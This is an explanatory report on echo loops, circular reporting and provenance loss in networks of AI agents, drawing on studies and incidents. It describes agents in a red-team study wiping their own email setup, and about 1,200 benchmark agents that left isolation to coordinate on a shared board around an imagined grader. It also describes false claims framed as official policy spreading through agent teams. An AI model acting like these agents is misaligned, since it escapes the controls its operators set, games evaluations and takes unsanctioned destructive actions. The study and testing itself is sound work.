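# Preventing Echo Loops and Provenance Loss in Networks of AI Agents

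## What happens when AI agents pass messages to one another?

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with software tools. The model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, writes a request, such as to search the web or edit a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes again, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Most agents also have some form of memory and, increasingly, a way to message other agents.

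Companies connect agents for the same reasons they connect departments. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a new employee. An HR agent processes the hire, an IT agent sets up the accounts, and a finance agent arranges the pay, and each needs something the others have. These exchanges can go wrong in two ways. Messages or claims can return to agents that have already handled them, and seem better supported merely because they came back. The record of where a claim came from can also be lost along the way, so that nobody can check it.

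Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer runs three agents. Agent A monitors trade news, agent B writes a daily briefing, and agent C maintains the supplier database, which all three can search.

1. Agent A finds an anonymous forum post according to which a valve supplier may close its plant in spring. A passes this on to B as an unsourced rumour.
2. B puts it in the briefing as "The supplier will close its plant in spring."
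3. C reads the briefing and files the sentence in the database.
4. A week later a manager asks A whether the rumour is true. A searches the database, finds the entry, and answers that the company's own records confirm it.

The manufacturer still has exactly one piece of evidence, the forum post.

### Why an agent takes in whatever it finds

A language model works from what it learned in training and the text in front of it, which is called its context. Engineers measure context in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the context window is the most text the model can take in at one time. Apart from its training, everything agent A can use to answer the manager is in that window: its developer's instructions, the question, its search results, its own recent output, and any messages from B or C. Text that has dropped out of the window is gone unless a tool fetches it again, so A can come across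 its own rumour a week later with no sign that it has handled it before.

A language model's context window does not firmly separate instructions to follow, information to rely on and text to examine. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with a database, where the right safeguards keep commands and stored data apart. A language model just predicts the next token from all the text so far. The post is about security problems, such as a screening model carrying out an instruction that a job applicant hid in a CV, but the missing boundary also matters for text that isn't meant to deceive. A laboratory measurement, a forum post and another agent's summary all arrive as tokens, and nothing in the tokens certifies who wrote them.

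Developers label parts of an agent's context as coming from sources such as the user, a tool or memory, and these labels can greatly affect whether the agent rejects an error. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's own reasoning and asked the agent to check its work. They then presented the same error, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in memory. In ten of twelve pairings of model and task, at least one of these outside labels significantly raised the share of errors that the agent openly rejected. The effect was largest for Llama-3.3-70B on a set of logic puzzles, where it flagged none of the errors in its own reasoning but 93% of them when they came as a user's message. Each pairing had only 30 problems, so the exact figures are rough.

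AI companies also train models to evaluate the information they receive. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to treat tool results, documents and the output of its own helper agents as information to evaluate, not as orders. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of an unreliable website. This is sensible advice, but an agent can follow it only if it can tell which kind of source it is dealing with. At step 4, agent A has a result labelled "supplier database". The label accurately names the place where A found the sentence, but nothing shows that the sentence came from a forum post.

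### Relaying, summarising and rereading

An agent relays content when it passes on something it received from another agent, whether it copies the text, rewords it or summarizes it. A hop is a single transfer of a message from a sender to a receiver. A message can contain many claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. B's briefing, for example, is one message with perhaps thirty claims, including the sentence about the plant, and each claim has its own history.

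Designers can hardly avoid having agents relay information as summaries, because context windows fill up. Anthropic's engineering guide describes a main agent giving narrow tasks to subagents, each of which may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The guide also describes compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the context window's limit and starts again from the summary. In effect, even a single agent relays information to itself. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later, and the source of a claim is such a detail.

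Rereading means taking in text that the same agent or another agent wrote earlier. Agents keep notes in files outside the context window and load them when needed. Claude used such notes to continue playing a Pokémon game for hours after its context was reset. These notes are useful, but they cause problems when several agents write them and a reader cannot tell whose observation or guess a line contains.

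Agents pass content through four kinds of channel. A direct message goes from one agent to another that the sender chooses. In a pipeline, agents run in a fixed order, and each one's output becomes the next one's input. Shared memory is a store, such as a database, folder or forum, that several agents read from and write to, and the writer may have stopped running long before another agent reads what it wrote. The public web works like shared memory without an owner. One agent can publish a page and another can find it through search, even if their operators don't know about each other.

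A network's topology is the pattern of who can send to whom. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a grid of zeros and ones, where $a_{ij} = 1$ means that agent *j*'s output enters agent *i*'s context. In a chain, each agent reads only the one before it. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not read one another. In business use, the central agent is usually an orchestrator that splits up a job, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. In a mesh, agents read several of their peers directly, and in a full mesh everyone reads everyone. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) also tests a cycle, which is a chain whose last agent sends to the first. It specifies a schedule as well as a topology, since an agent can pass on only what has reached it by its turn.

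Under Xie and colleagues' definition, the manufacturer's agents form a cycle, although they appear to form a chain. A messages B, B briefs C, and a diagram of the system would probably stop there. But C writes to a database that A reads, so C's output enters A's context and the grid needs one more 1 to record that link. Shared memory often adds links that nobody included in the diagram.

### How the rumour hardens

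Models often make the mistake in step 2. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. They used another model, which they had checked against human readers, to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases of scientific sentences changed the level of certainty. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One real radiology report gave a lung disease as one of several possible explanations for a finding, but the paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease.

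The effect can build up over successive hops. On the medical sentences, one Claude 4.5 model had made 20% of examples more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. On the scientific sentences, most of the shift came with the first paraphrase. Many paraphrases kept the hedge, and several of the five models are small compared with the strongest ones of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over. But a busy network rewrites thousands of sentences, and one lost "may" is enough to start a rumour like the manufacturer's.

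In step 3, the sentence appears to come from a more credible source, and C may not check it before using it. Reid and colleagues write that an agent typically accepts a peer's flawed output as a premise for its own work, where a human colleague might do a sanity check. This is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. The models that Chen and colleagues tested adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time by default, although a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed that resistance. However, those tests used sums and logic puzzles, which a model can work out again for itself, whereas C cannot work out for itself whether a plant will close.

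C can apply an indirect test, but *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) gives reason to doubt the obvious ones. Tests of agreement, consistency and source authority each left a way for a falsehood to enter shared memory and reach a later agent's answer. The manufacturer's rumour would do well on all three, because it contradicts nothing in the database and comes from the company's own briefing.

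By step 4, the sentence has lost its hedge and its source, and it now appears somewhere that looks trustworthy. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which agents store early errors as assumptions and the errors "later reappear as apparent corroboration". The paper is an argument for better record-keeping, not an experiment.

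### Three separate failures

The rumour example involves two failures, circular reporting and provenance loss. A network of agents can also have a third, the message loop, which isn't in the example so far. These are different problems, so we shouldn't expect one fix to solve them all.

A message loop is an exchange in which each message triggers another, with nothing to end it. Suppose agents A and B are both instructed to acknowledge every message. A sends a routine update, B thanks A, A acknowledges the thanks, and the two continue, running up usage charges until someone notices. Reid and colleagues list such conversational loops among the ways communication between agents fails. The loop is the only fault in this example, because the acknowledgements contain no claim that could gain support and the log records who sent each one.

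Circular reporting, a term familiar from journalism and intelligence work, means that a claim returns by another route and an agent takes it as independent support for itself. This is what happens at step 4, and it happens without a message loop: the traffic stops by itself after a few hops, and a monitor on the lookout for runaway exchanges would find nothing. It does not require a lost origin either. Give C better habits, and let the database entry read "from B's briefing, from A's message, from an anonymous forum post". The trail is now complete. If A just counts the places where the claim appears and never follows the trail, A will still report two sources where there is one. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) puts the difficulty in terms of five agents that repeat the same claim: they may have made five discoveries, or they may all be echoing one stale note. (How much false confidence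 this produces is a matter of arithmetic, which a later section works through.)

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from, what supports it and who changed it along the way. Provenance loss means that this record no longer leads back to the origin. This can happen even without step 4. B leaves out the forum post, C files the sentence, and a purchasing manager reads the entry once and gives it the weight of a single unsupported statement. No agent has received its own claim back and nobody has counted anything twice, but a manager who wants to check the claim has no source to trace it to, even if the rumour is true. Cao and Dou (2026) add in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that once agents have rephrased and expanded a claim, it is hard to tell whether a given detail came from an early agent or a later one.

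Ordinary logs are of limited help in tracing a claim to its source. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that existing systems often record sources or tool calls, but do little to link these records to individual claims, the history of a memory entry or the path between agents. The manufacturer's log, for example, will show that B sent C a briefing on Tuesday, but not which of A's messages, if any, the twelfth sentence is based on.

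An echo loop occurs when content returns to agents that have already produced or processed it. The term covers both message loops and circular reporting. Provenance loss is a separate fault, but it makes circular reporting much harder to catch. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how the two work together. As agents summarise and recirculate reports, the agreement between the reports can become more visible than their common source, and a connection that some agent merely inferred can end up presented as a verified conclusion. Message loops and circular reporting still need different remedies. A limit on the number of hops would end the exchange of thanks between A and B, but the rumour needs so few hops that it would probably stay within any limit that still allowed useful work.

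### What rewriting changes

Networks that relay messages, such as email and the discussion network Usenet, had trouble with loops and duplicates long before language models. But the copies they passed on matched the original apart from some routing information at the top, so a server could recognise a returning message by its identifier without interpreting its content.

This easy test fails when agents rewrite messages. "The plant may close", "the supplier will shut its site in spring" and "expect no valves after April" could be versions of one message, yet they share almost no words, and the last makes a slightly different claim. An agent that rewords a message can also add or drop details, and it can drop a hedge or an attribution as easily as any other words. Cao and Dou passed unsupported claims through five agents in a row and asked each for a concise "verified" summary, although none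 had new evidence. When the agents received only plain text, the average distance in meaning from the original claim grew at every stage.

A claim can continue to have effects even after it disappears from the text. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. Suppose a purchasing agent reads the database and orders six months' stock of valves "to secure supply". The order does not mention the plant, so comparing their wording would not connect it with the forum post, but there would be no reason for the order without the rumour. If another agent sees the unusually large order and infers that the supplier must be in trouble, the rumour has spread again without any agent repeating it.

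## What failures have been recorded?

The manufacturer's three agents are invented, but researchers have watched real agents fail in similar ways. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed account of message loops. In February 2026, the team gave several agents their own email accounts, file storage and memory, and put them on the chat service Discord. They then invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging channels and tools.

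OpenClaw can also start an agent when nobody has written to it. By default it runs the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and it can run cron jobs, which are tasks scheduled for a particular time. A language model does nothing until software calls it, so a loop between two agents can continue only if each new message, or a timer, starts another run.

### Agents that kept each other talking

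The work on loops began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one of them, called Flux. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages to get them to write more. The team then made four attempts to cause a real loop.

In the first, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files for recent changes until it found none. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, and reported that the files were stable. Ash sensibly applied the stopping condition in the request.

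The second request, unlike the first, had no stopping point. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch the same file for signs that it was out of date, so every check changed the file being checked. Ash wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and set both to run forever, so the programs looped rather than Ash itself. It then announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

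The fourth attempt did produce a message loop. A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux that whenever one of them posted a message, the other should reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They started with a question about how agents should coordinate, continued for about an hour, and designed a protocol for working together. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The agents then stopped the cron jobs driving the exchange, without a human telling them to.

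The one-hour figure corrects an earlier version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and ended when the owner intervened. The current version dates the whole exchange to 8 February and links to the logs, so it is the one to use, although the more dramatic nine-day account will probably keep circulating for a while. The one-hour figure is also not a clean measure of the agents' restraint, because OpenClaw's cron jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, two days after the relay.

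The agents were following an order, so the case is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves. It better shows that a single instruction from an outsider, with no stopping point, can be enough to start one.

### Agents that did not recognise what they had already handled

The third attempt went wrong in a way nobody had planned. A researcher asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on their recent projects. Discord tagged Flux's own messages with Flux's user ID, and when Flux read them back, it mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It concluded that this was "the same agent in two session contexts", or a copy made from the same files, and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly worked out that Flux was reading its own messages but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the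 confusion and ended the conversation.

This is an echo loop, since Flux's output came back to it as input. The tag on the messages correctly identified an account, but Flux needed a label showing that it had written the messages itself, in this conversation. The episode was not circular reporting, because Flux did not treat the "twin" as independent confirmation of anything. It came close, though, because any code the twin posted would have matched Flux's own exactly, and the match would have looked like proof that the twin existed.

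While the team was still configuring the agents, one of them repeatedly answered emails it had already answered, because its instructions to check its email and respond when appropriate contained no stopping condition. The team first told the agent to find its own way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Getting the instruction to work took several days.

The email agent kept replying to the same emails because each check of the inbox returned them as if they were new. This was not strictly a message loop, since the agent would have continued even if nobody had replied. If the recipient had been an agent with the same instructions, however, it would have answered each surplus reply repeatedly, and the traffic would have grown with each round.

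Ash, by contrast, tried to stop responding but couldn't. A researcher objected to being named in one of Ash's posts and eventually demanded that Ash leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but responded again whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Any message to Ash started another run, regardless of what it had announced before.

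### An accusation on Moltbook

Message loops are fairly easy to spot in a log, but it is harder to notice that a claim has changed or lost its origin as agents pass it on. In the clearest example in *Agents of Chaos*, the team learned of the problem only because acquaintances outside the laboratory told them.

A researcher called Natalie gave an AI agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup instead, after Natalie had approved the idea twice. Ash's owner later found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published its version of events on Moltbook, a social network that registered 2.6 million AI agents in its first weeks. A day later, the team heard that another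 agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information (Natalie's password) without authorization".

Most of this charge is wrong. Natalie had volunteered the password, which was made up, and had asked for the deletion. The email also still existed. (Ash's owner had not agreed to lose the email setup, but the charge was about the password.) By the time the story reached the list, it left out Natalie's consent and described a crime. The entry has since disappeared, so nobody can check whether the other agent misread Ash's post or got the story through another agent. The case therefore shows provenance loss as well as distortion. It doesn't show an echo loop, because there is no sign that the accusation came back to Ash as new information.

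The same kind of failure can occur without a public forum. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records a pipeline whose later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. This happened partly because a strict sequence gives later agents no built-in chance to go back and verify anything. Like agent C in the valve example, these agents received a firm statement and had no way to see what it was based on.

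### One false belief among 1,200 agents

In the largest recorded case, many agents shared a false belief about how OpenAI was scoring them. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from this message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

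The agents on the board wrote in their reasoning that a scorer would read the transcript of their work and fail any answer they had not reached in the intended way, and they acted on this belief. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no scorer that read transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, projects designed around the imagined check probably made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until another project displaced them a day or two later.

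There is good reason to suspect that the agents each arrived at this belief separately, rather than through messages. About 95% of them were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model. Under their instructions, only one route to the answer would count. Many also read the published paper about the benchmark and inferred from it that a scorer would check their transcripts. Copies of one model, given the same instructions and the same paper, can easily make the same mistake without communicating.

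Agents also spread the belief through messages. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. In one message, it described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", the board's shorthand for the supposed check, and stated this as fact without mentioning that it was inferred from a paper. The newcomer became a leading coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. Agents that received such work could build on the belief without having opened the paper. The shared shorthand also suggests that agents copied from one another, although copies of one model might coin the same term independently.

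Both things probably happened, and a filter may have made the board look even more unanimous. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates behaviour that spreads from agent to agent from behaviour that a shared environment causes in many agents at once. Anderson thinks some behaviour did spread in this incident, but that the strength of this effect "is not yet clear", partly because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways around their task. A similar filter may have applied to the belief about scoring. An agent that expected no check would have had little reason to stay and would probably have submitted its answer and stopped running, leaving the board to agents that did expect one.

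Transcripts can sometimes settle such questions, as a smaller example shows. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent created its own. In its reasoning, it called this a new convention, so the investigators judged that it had thought of the idea independently. Later, an agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. This was the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. Tracing the belief about scoring in the same way would require checking whether each agent first saw the idea in the paper or on the board. Without such a count, nobody knows how much each route contributed.

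Agents on the board did correct some other mistakes. Their working environments occasionally restarted without warning, and an early theory was that memory errors were the cause. The theory fell out of favour after many agents reported restarts with hardly any memory in use. When one agent predicted the next wave of restarts on very little evidence, the prediction failed and others quickly debunked it. Agents could correct these mistakes because many of them could observe restarts for themselves. Scoring, however, began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so hardly any agents on the board could report that the check did not exist.

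To the extent that the agents reasoned separately, they made the same mistake independently, and there was no echo loop. Where the belief passed from agent to agent as a bare fact, the failure was provenance loss. The closest thing to circular reporting was a misunderstanding by the agent that started the board. Its first message led other agents to discover that they could post there too, but when their messages appeared, it apparently concluded that many agents had independently had the idea at the same moment.

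The agents do not seem to have corrected the belief before most of the activity ended. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same time, probably because an outside process shut them down.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read and summarize most of the material for this account, because the investigators had only six days and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and they often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The broad facts, such as the number of messages, are probably reliable. The details of who got which idea from whom are less certain, because they come from the agents' summaries, and the investigators warn that they could not check all of them by hand.

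### How often does this happen?

None of these cases shows how often failures happen. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate a rate. They wanted to show that certain weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and they had twenty people trying to produce failures. They also let several people use the same agent, which OpenClaw advises against. Both conditions would make failures more frequent than in ordinary use. However, their agents seldom acted without human instructions, which probably made loops rarer than they would be among more independent agents.

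*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a count of failures. The researchers collected traces (records of complete runs) from seven systems in which agents cooperate on tasks such as writing software or solving mathematics problems, and sorted the failures into 14 types. The table shows the two types most relevant to loops.

| Type of failure | Share of failures, April 2025 version (about 200 traces) | Share of failures, October 2025 version (1,642 traces) |
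|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps that are already complete | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Not recognising that the task is finished | 9.8% | 12.4% |

In both versions, a little over a quarter of the failures involved repeating or not stopping. These are shares of failures, not of runs, so they don't give the chance that a given run will get stuck. They also don't measure message loops specifically, because a single agent that redoes its own work counts as a repetition even if no other agent sends it anything. Cemri and colleagues deliberately left out mere inefficiency. In one run, two agents took ten rounds to fetch ten songs from a playlist, one song at a time, when a single request would have done. The figures exclude such an exchange if the task succeeds.

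The labels are fairly reliable. When three experts first classified the same traces, their agreement was weak, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They refined the definitions until they reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.77 against the experts, then labelled most of the traces. The age of the traces is a bigger concern, because the systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.

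Newer models still have trouble stopping. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published a follow-up with IBM on agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Runs with Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 types of failure each, and runs with the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. Not knowing when to stop remained a "critical bottleneck" and was one of the failures most likely to ruin a run. Those models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the follow-up does not give a new rate for loops between agents.

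Repetition is often harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, perhaps because investigating a problem normally involves going back over it. The paper also gives overall shares for types of failure, including 15.7% for repetition and 12.4% for not recognising the end of a task. It presents these figures as coming from its own runs, but they match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal place, so they almost certainly come from the same count and do not independently confirm it.

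It is also unclear how far the figures apply to agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) objects that the systems in the original count shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and argues that step repetition does not arise when each agent holds its own context. That claim seems too strong, because the email agent in *Agents of Chaos* had its own context and still repeated itself.

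There is even less evidence about circular reporting and provenance loss, because neither is among the 14 types. An instance of either would probably be classified under a broader heading such as inadequate checking, which is where *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* puts its pipeline with the unverified evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* adds a type called "lineage discontinuity" (lineage is the chain of records behind an item) and finds no counterpart for it in the older list. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) focuses on how agents' discussions go wrong, but only in runs that ended in a wrong answer. That is a reasonable way to study how failures develop, but it doesn't show how often the same patterns occur in runs that end well.

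The recorded cases are probably also a skewed sample. People notice message loops because they run up costs and fill the logs. Circular reporting produces an answer that appears to have several sources, and people rarely investigate an answer that seems well supported. The shortage of recorded cases is therefore poor evidence that circular reporting is rare. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error and following it from agent to agent, since they know from the start which claim is false and where it came from.

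## When do agents amplify an error instead of correcting it?

When researchers plant an error among agents, the agents often correct it if they can work out the answer themselves, but tend to pass it on if they have only one another's word for it. The error spreads faster when more of the agents read each other's output.

### What rewriting does along a chain

An agent in a chain cannot restore a hedge that an earlier agent dropped, so losses tend to pile up.

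Hedges seem to disappear more slowly over repeated paraphrases than a constant rate of loss would predict. In the paraphrasing tests by Belem and colleagues, one model made a fifth of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase, and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had the same chance of changing a sentence that was still intact, the figure after five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Some sentences probably lose their hedges more easily than others, though later paraphrases may also restore some caution.

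Shortening only partly explains why sentences changed in certainty, because this also happened when the paraphrase was about as long as the original. Automatic scores for similarity in meaning stayed high through repeated rewrites, so a monitor that checks only whether each version still resembles the original could easily miss the loss of a word like "may".

Rewriting can also replace one detail with another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed political ideas along chains of up to ten hops. The agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. One message began as a claim that AI agents depend on "the American technological ecosystem". Several agents later, it no longer mentioned America and was about the processor type and operating system of the agents' test environment. Each agent had retold the idea in its own words, which often changed it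 into something agents accepted more easily.

Researchers first studied this drift with versions of the game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), models passed texts down a chain while researchers tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Biases too small to matter in one output could build up and pull texts towards typical end states, or "attractors". *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used chains of translations and found that adding steps, languages or models often increased the distortion.

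These early chains are a poor guide to how fast text drifts today, because models have improved and drift also depends on the instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that asking agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may preserve more of it than just asking them to relay it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) extended the chain to 100 rewrites and had people read either the original or the final version. It describes the chain as a filter whose changes human readers may not notice or may even reward.

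### A chain that removed errors

A chain of agents can also improve a text, at least by some measures. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) did 500 runs in which two or three agents took turns writing about one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines or the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original request and every earlier answer before writing its own.

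The researchers split each answer into single claims and gave each claim a hallucination score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). The score combined a comparison with reference facts and the verdict of a judge model. They then averaged the scores for each answer and divided the last answer's score by the first's:

$$\text{amplification factor} = \frac{H_{\text{last}}}{H_{\text{first}}}$$

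A factor above 1 means the chain made the errors worse. In chains of two agents, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84. In chains of three, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64.

Accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Accuracy and the hallucination score can fall together because an agent can lower its hallucination score by deleting claims, including true ones. The researchers followed claims from one answer to the next and found that agents corrected 35%, weakened 19%, left 21% as wrong as before, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In about 4% of cases, agents distorted or needlessly removed a claim that had been correct.

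However, much of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The scores by position in the chain match the scores by model exactly, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Llama 3 may have written more cautious answers than GPT-5.3. In a smaller test with all six possible orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last, with almost the same accuracy. So seeing earlier drafts probably helped, but it cut the score by about a fifth, not by more than a third.

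The agents in this experiment could also check against the original request and some knowledge of photosynthesis from their training, but agent C has nothing similar to check the rumour against. The paper also lists experiments on chains of five and seven agents and on chains with planted errors, but gives no results for them, so it doesn't show whether the improvement continues in longer chains.

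### How a claim spreads through a network

In a network, an agent may receive the same claim from several neighbours. Xie and colleagues describe this with a model much like those used for epidemics. In each round, the probability that agent *i* has adopted a false claim changes as follows:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

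- $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*.
- $\delta$ (delta) is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks the facts.
- $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and 0 if it does not.
- $\beta$ (beta) is the probability that one neighbour holding the claim persuades agent *i* in a given round.

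The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it. The second is the share of agents that did not hold it, multiplied by the probability that at least one neighbour persuades them. The product $\prod$ is the probability that every neighbour fails to persuade them.

Suppose β is 0.3 and an agent reads three neighbours, all of which hold the claim. Each neighbour fails to pass it on with probability 0.7, so all three fail with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. The agent adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.343, or about 0.66. With one neighbour the probability would be 0.3, and with six it would be about 0.88. If each of the three neighbours had only a 50% chance of holding the claim, the probability would drop to about 0.39.

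This calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent. That is doubtful if the neighbours run on the same model or all relay the same forum post, because a claim that fails to persuade an agent once will probably fail again. The true probability would then lie somewhere between 0.3 and 0.66. (Whether three repetitions should persuade a rational reader at all is the subject of the next section.)

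### When an error takes off

An error grows when each agent that adopts it creates, on average, more than one new adopter before dropping it. Suppose four agents all read one another, so each has three readers. If each reader has a 30% chance of adopting the claim each round (β = 0.3), the first adopter persuades about 0.9 agents per round. If an adopter has a 50% chance of dropping the claim each round (δ = 0.5), it holds the claim for two rounds on average and creates about 1.8 new adopters, so the error spreads. With only one reader per agent, each adopter would create about 0.6 new adopters and the error would die out. With three readers, agents would need more than a 90% chance of dropping the claim each round to stop the error from growing.

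Papadopoulos and colleagues give a simpler version for agents that meet in pairs. If agents pass on an idea with probability *p* at each meeting, it tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. At *p* = 0.2, for example, that means more than five others.

For networks in which some agents have more readers than others, Xie and colleagues write the threshold as

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

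Here $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the grid of links, which measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. It is 3 for four agents that all read each other and about 1.7 for a hub that exchanges messages with three workers. It is 1 for a one-way cycle and 0 for any network without a loop. For the manufacturer's agents it is 1, because the shared database turns their apparent chain into a cycle.

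An error can reach every agent in a chain without returning to any of them, so a value of 0 does not make a chain safe. Xie and colleagues tested their model by giving one of five agents a random codeword and counting how many agents repeated it. After five rounds, the codeword had reached 92% of agents in a chain, 98% in a full mesh and all of them in a star. The formula fitted the results well, with β at 0.92 for the chain and 0.37 for the mesh. The fitted δ was at most 0.025, but this is weak evidence of how often agents correct false claims, since a meaningless codeword contains nothing to correct.

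### What happened to planted errors

Xie and colleagues then planted a false claim in teams of three or four agents, built with six different software frameworks. They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions, and it spread to nearly all the other agents. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it reached the workers as soon as the central agent adopted it, and in meshes it reached every agent within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

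In the two star networks, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent. An error that began with a worker reached only 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, because the other workers would see it only if the central agent passed it on.

An agent has good reason to trust its own standing instructions, so this experiment mainly shows how far an error spreads once an agent believes it. In a second experiment, the researchers sent the false claim as an ordinary message. A plainly stated claim seldom reached the team's final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where it did in 47% of runs. But when the researchers presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it usually reached the final result.

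| Framework | Topology | Agents that adopted an error in the first agent's instructions | Runs in which an error presented as official policy reached the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89% | 85–97% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 98–100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 95–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 32–52% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 100% |

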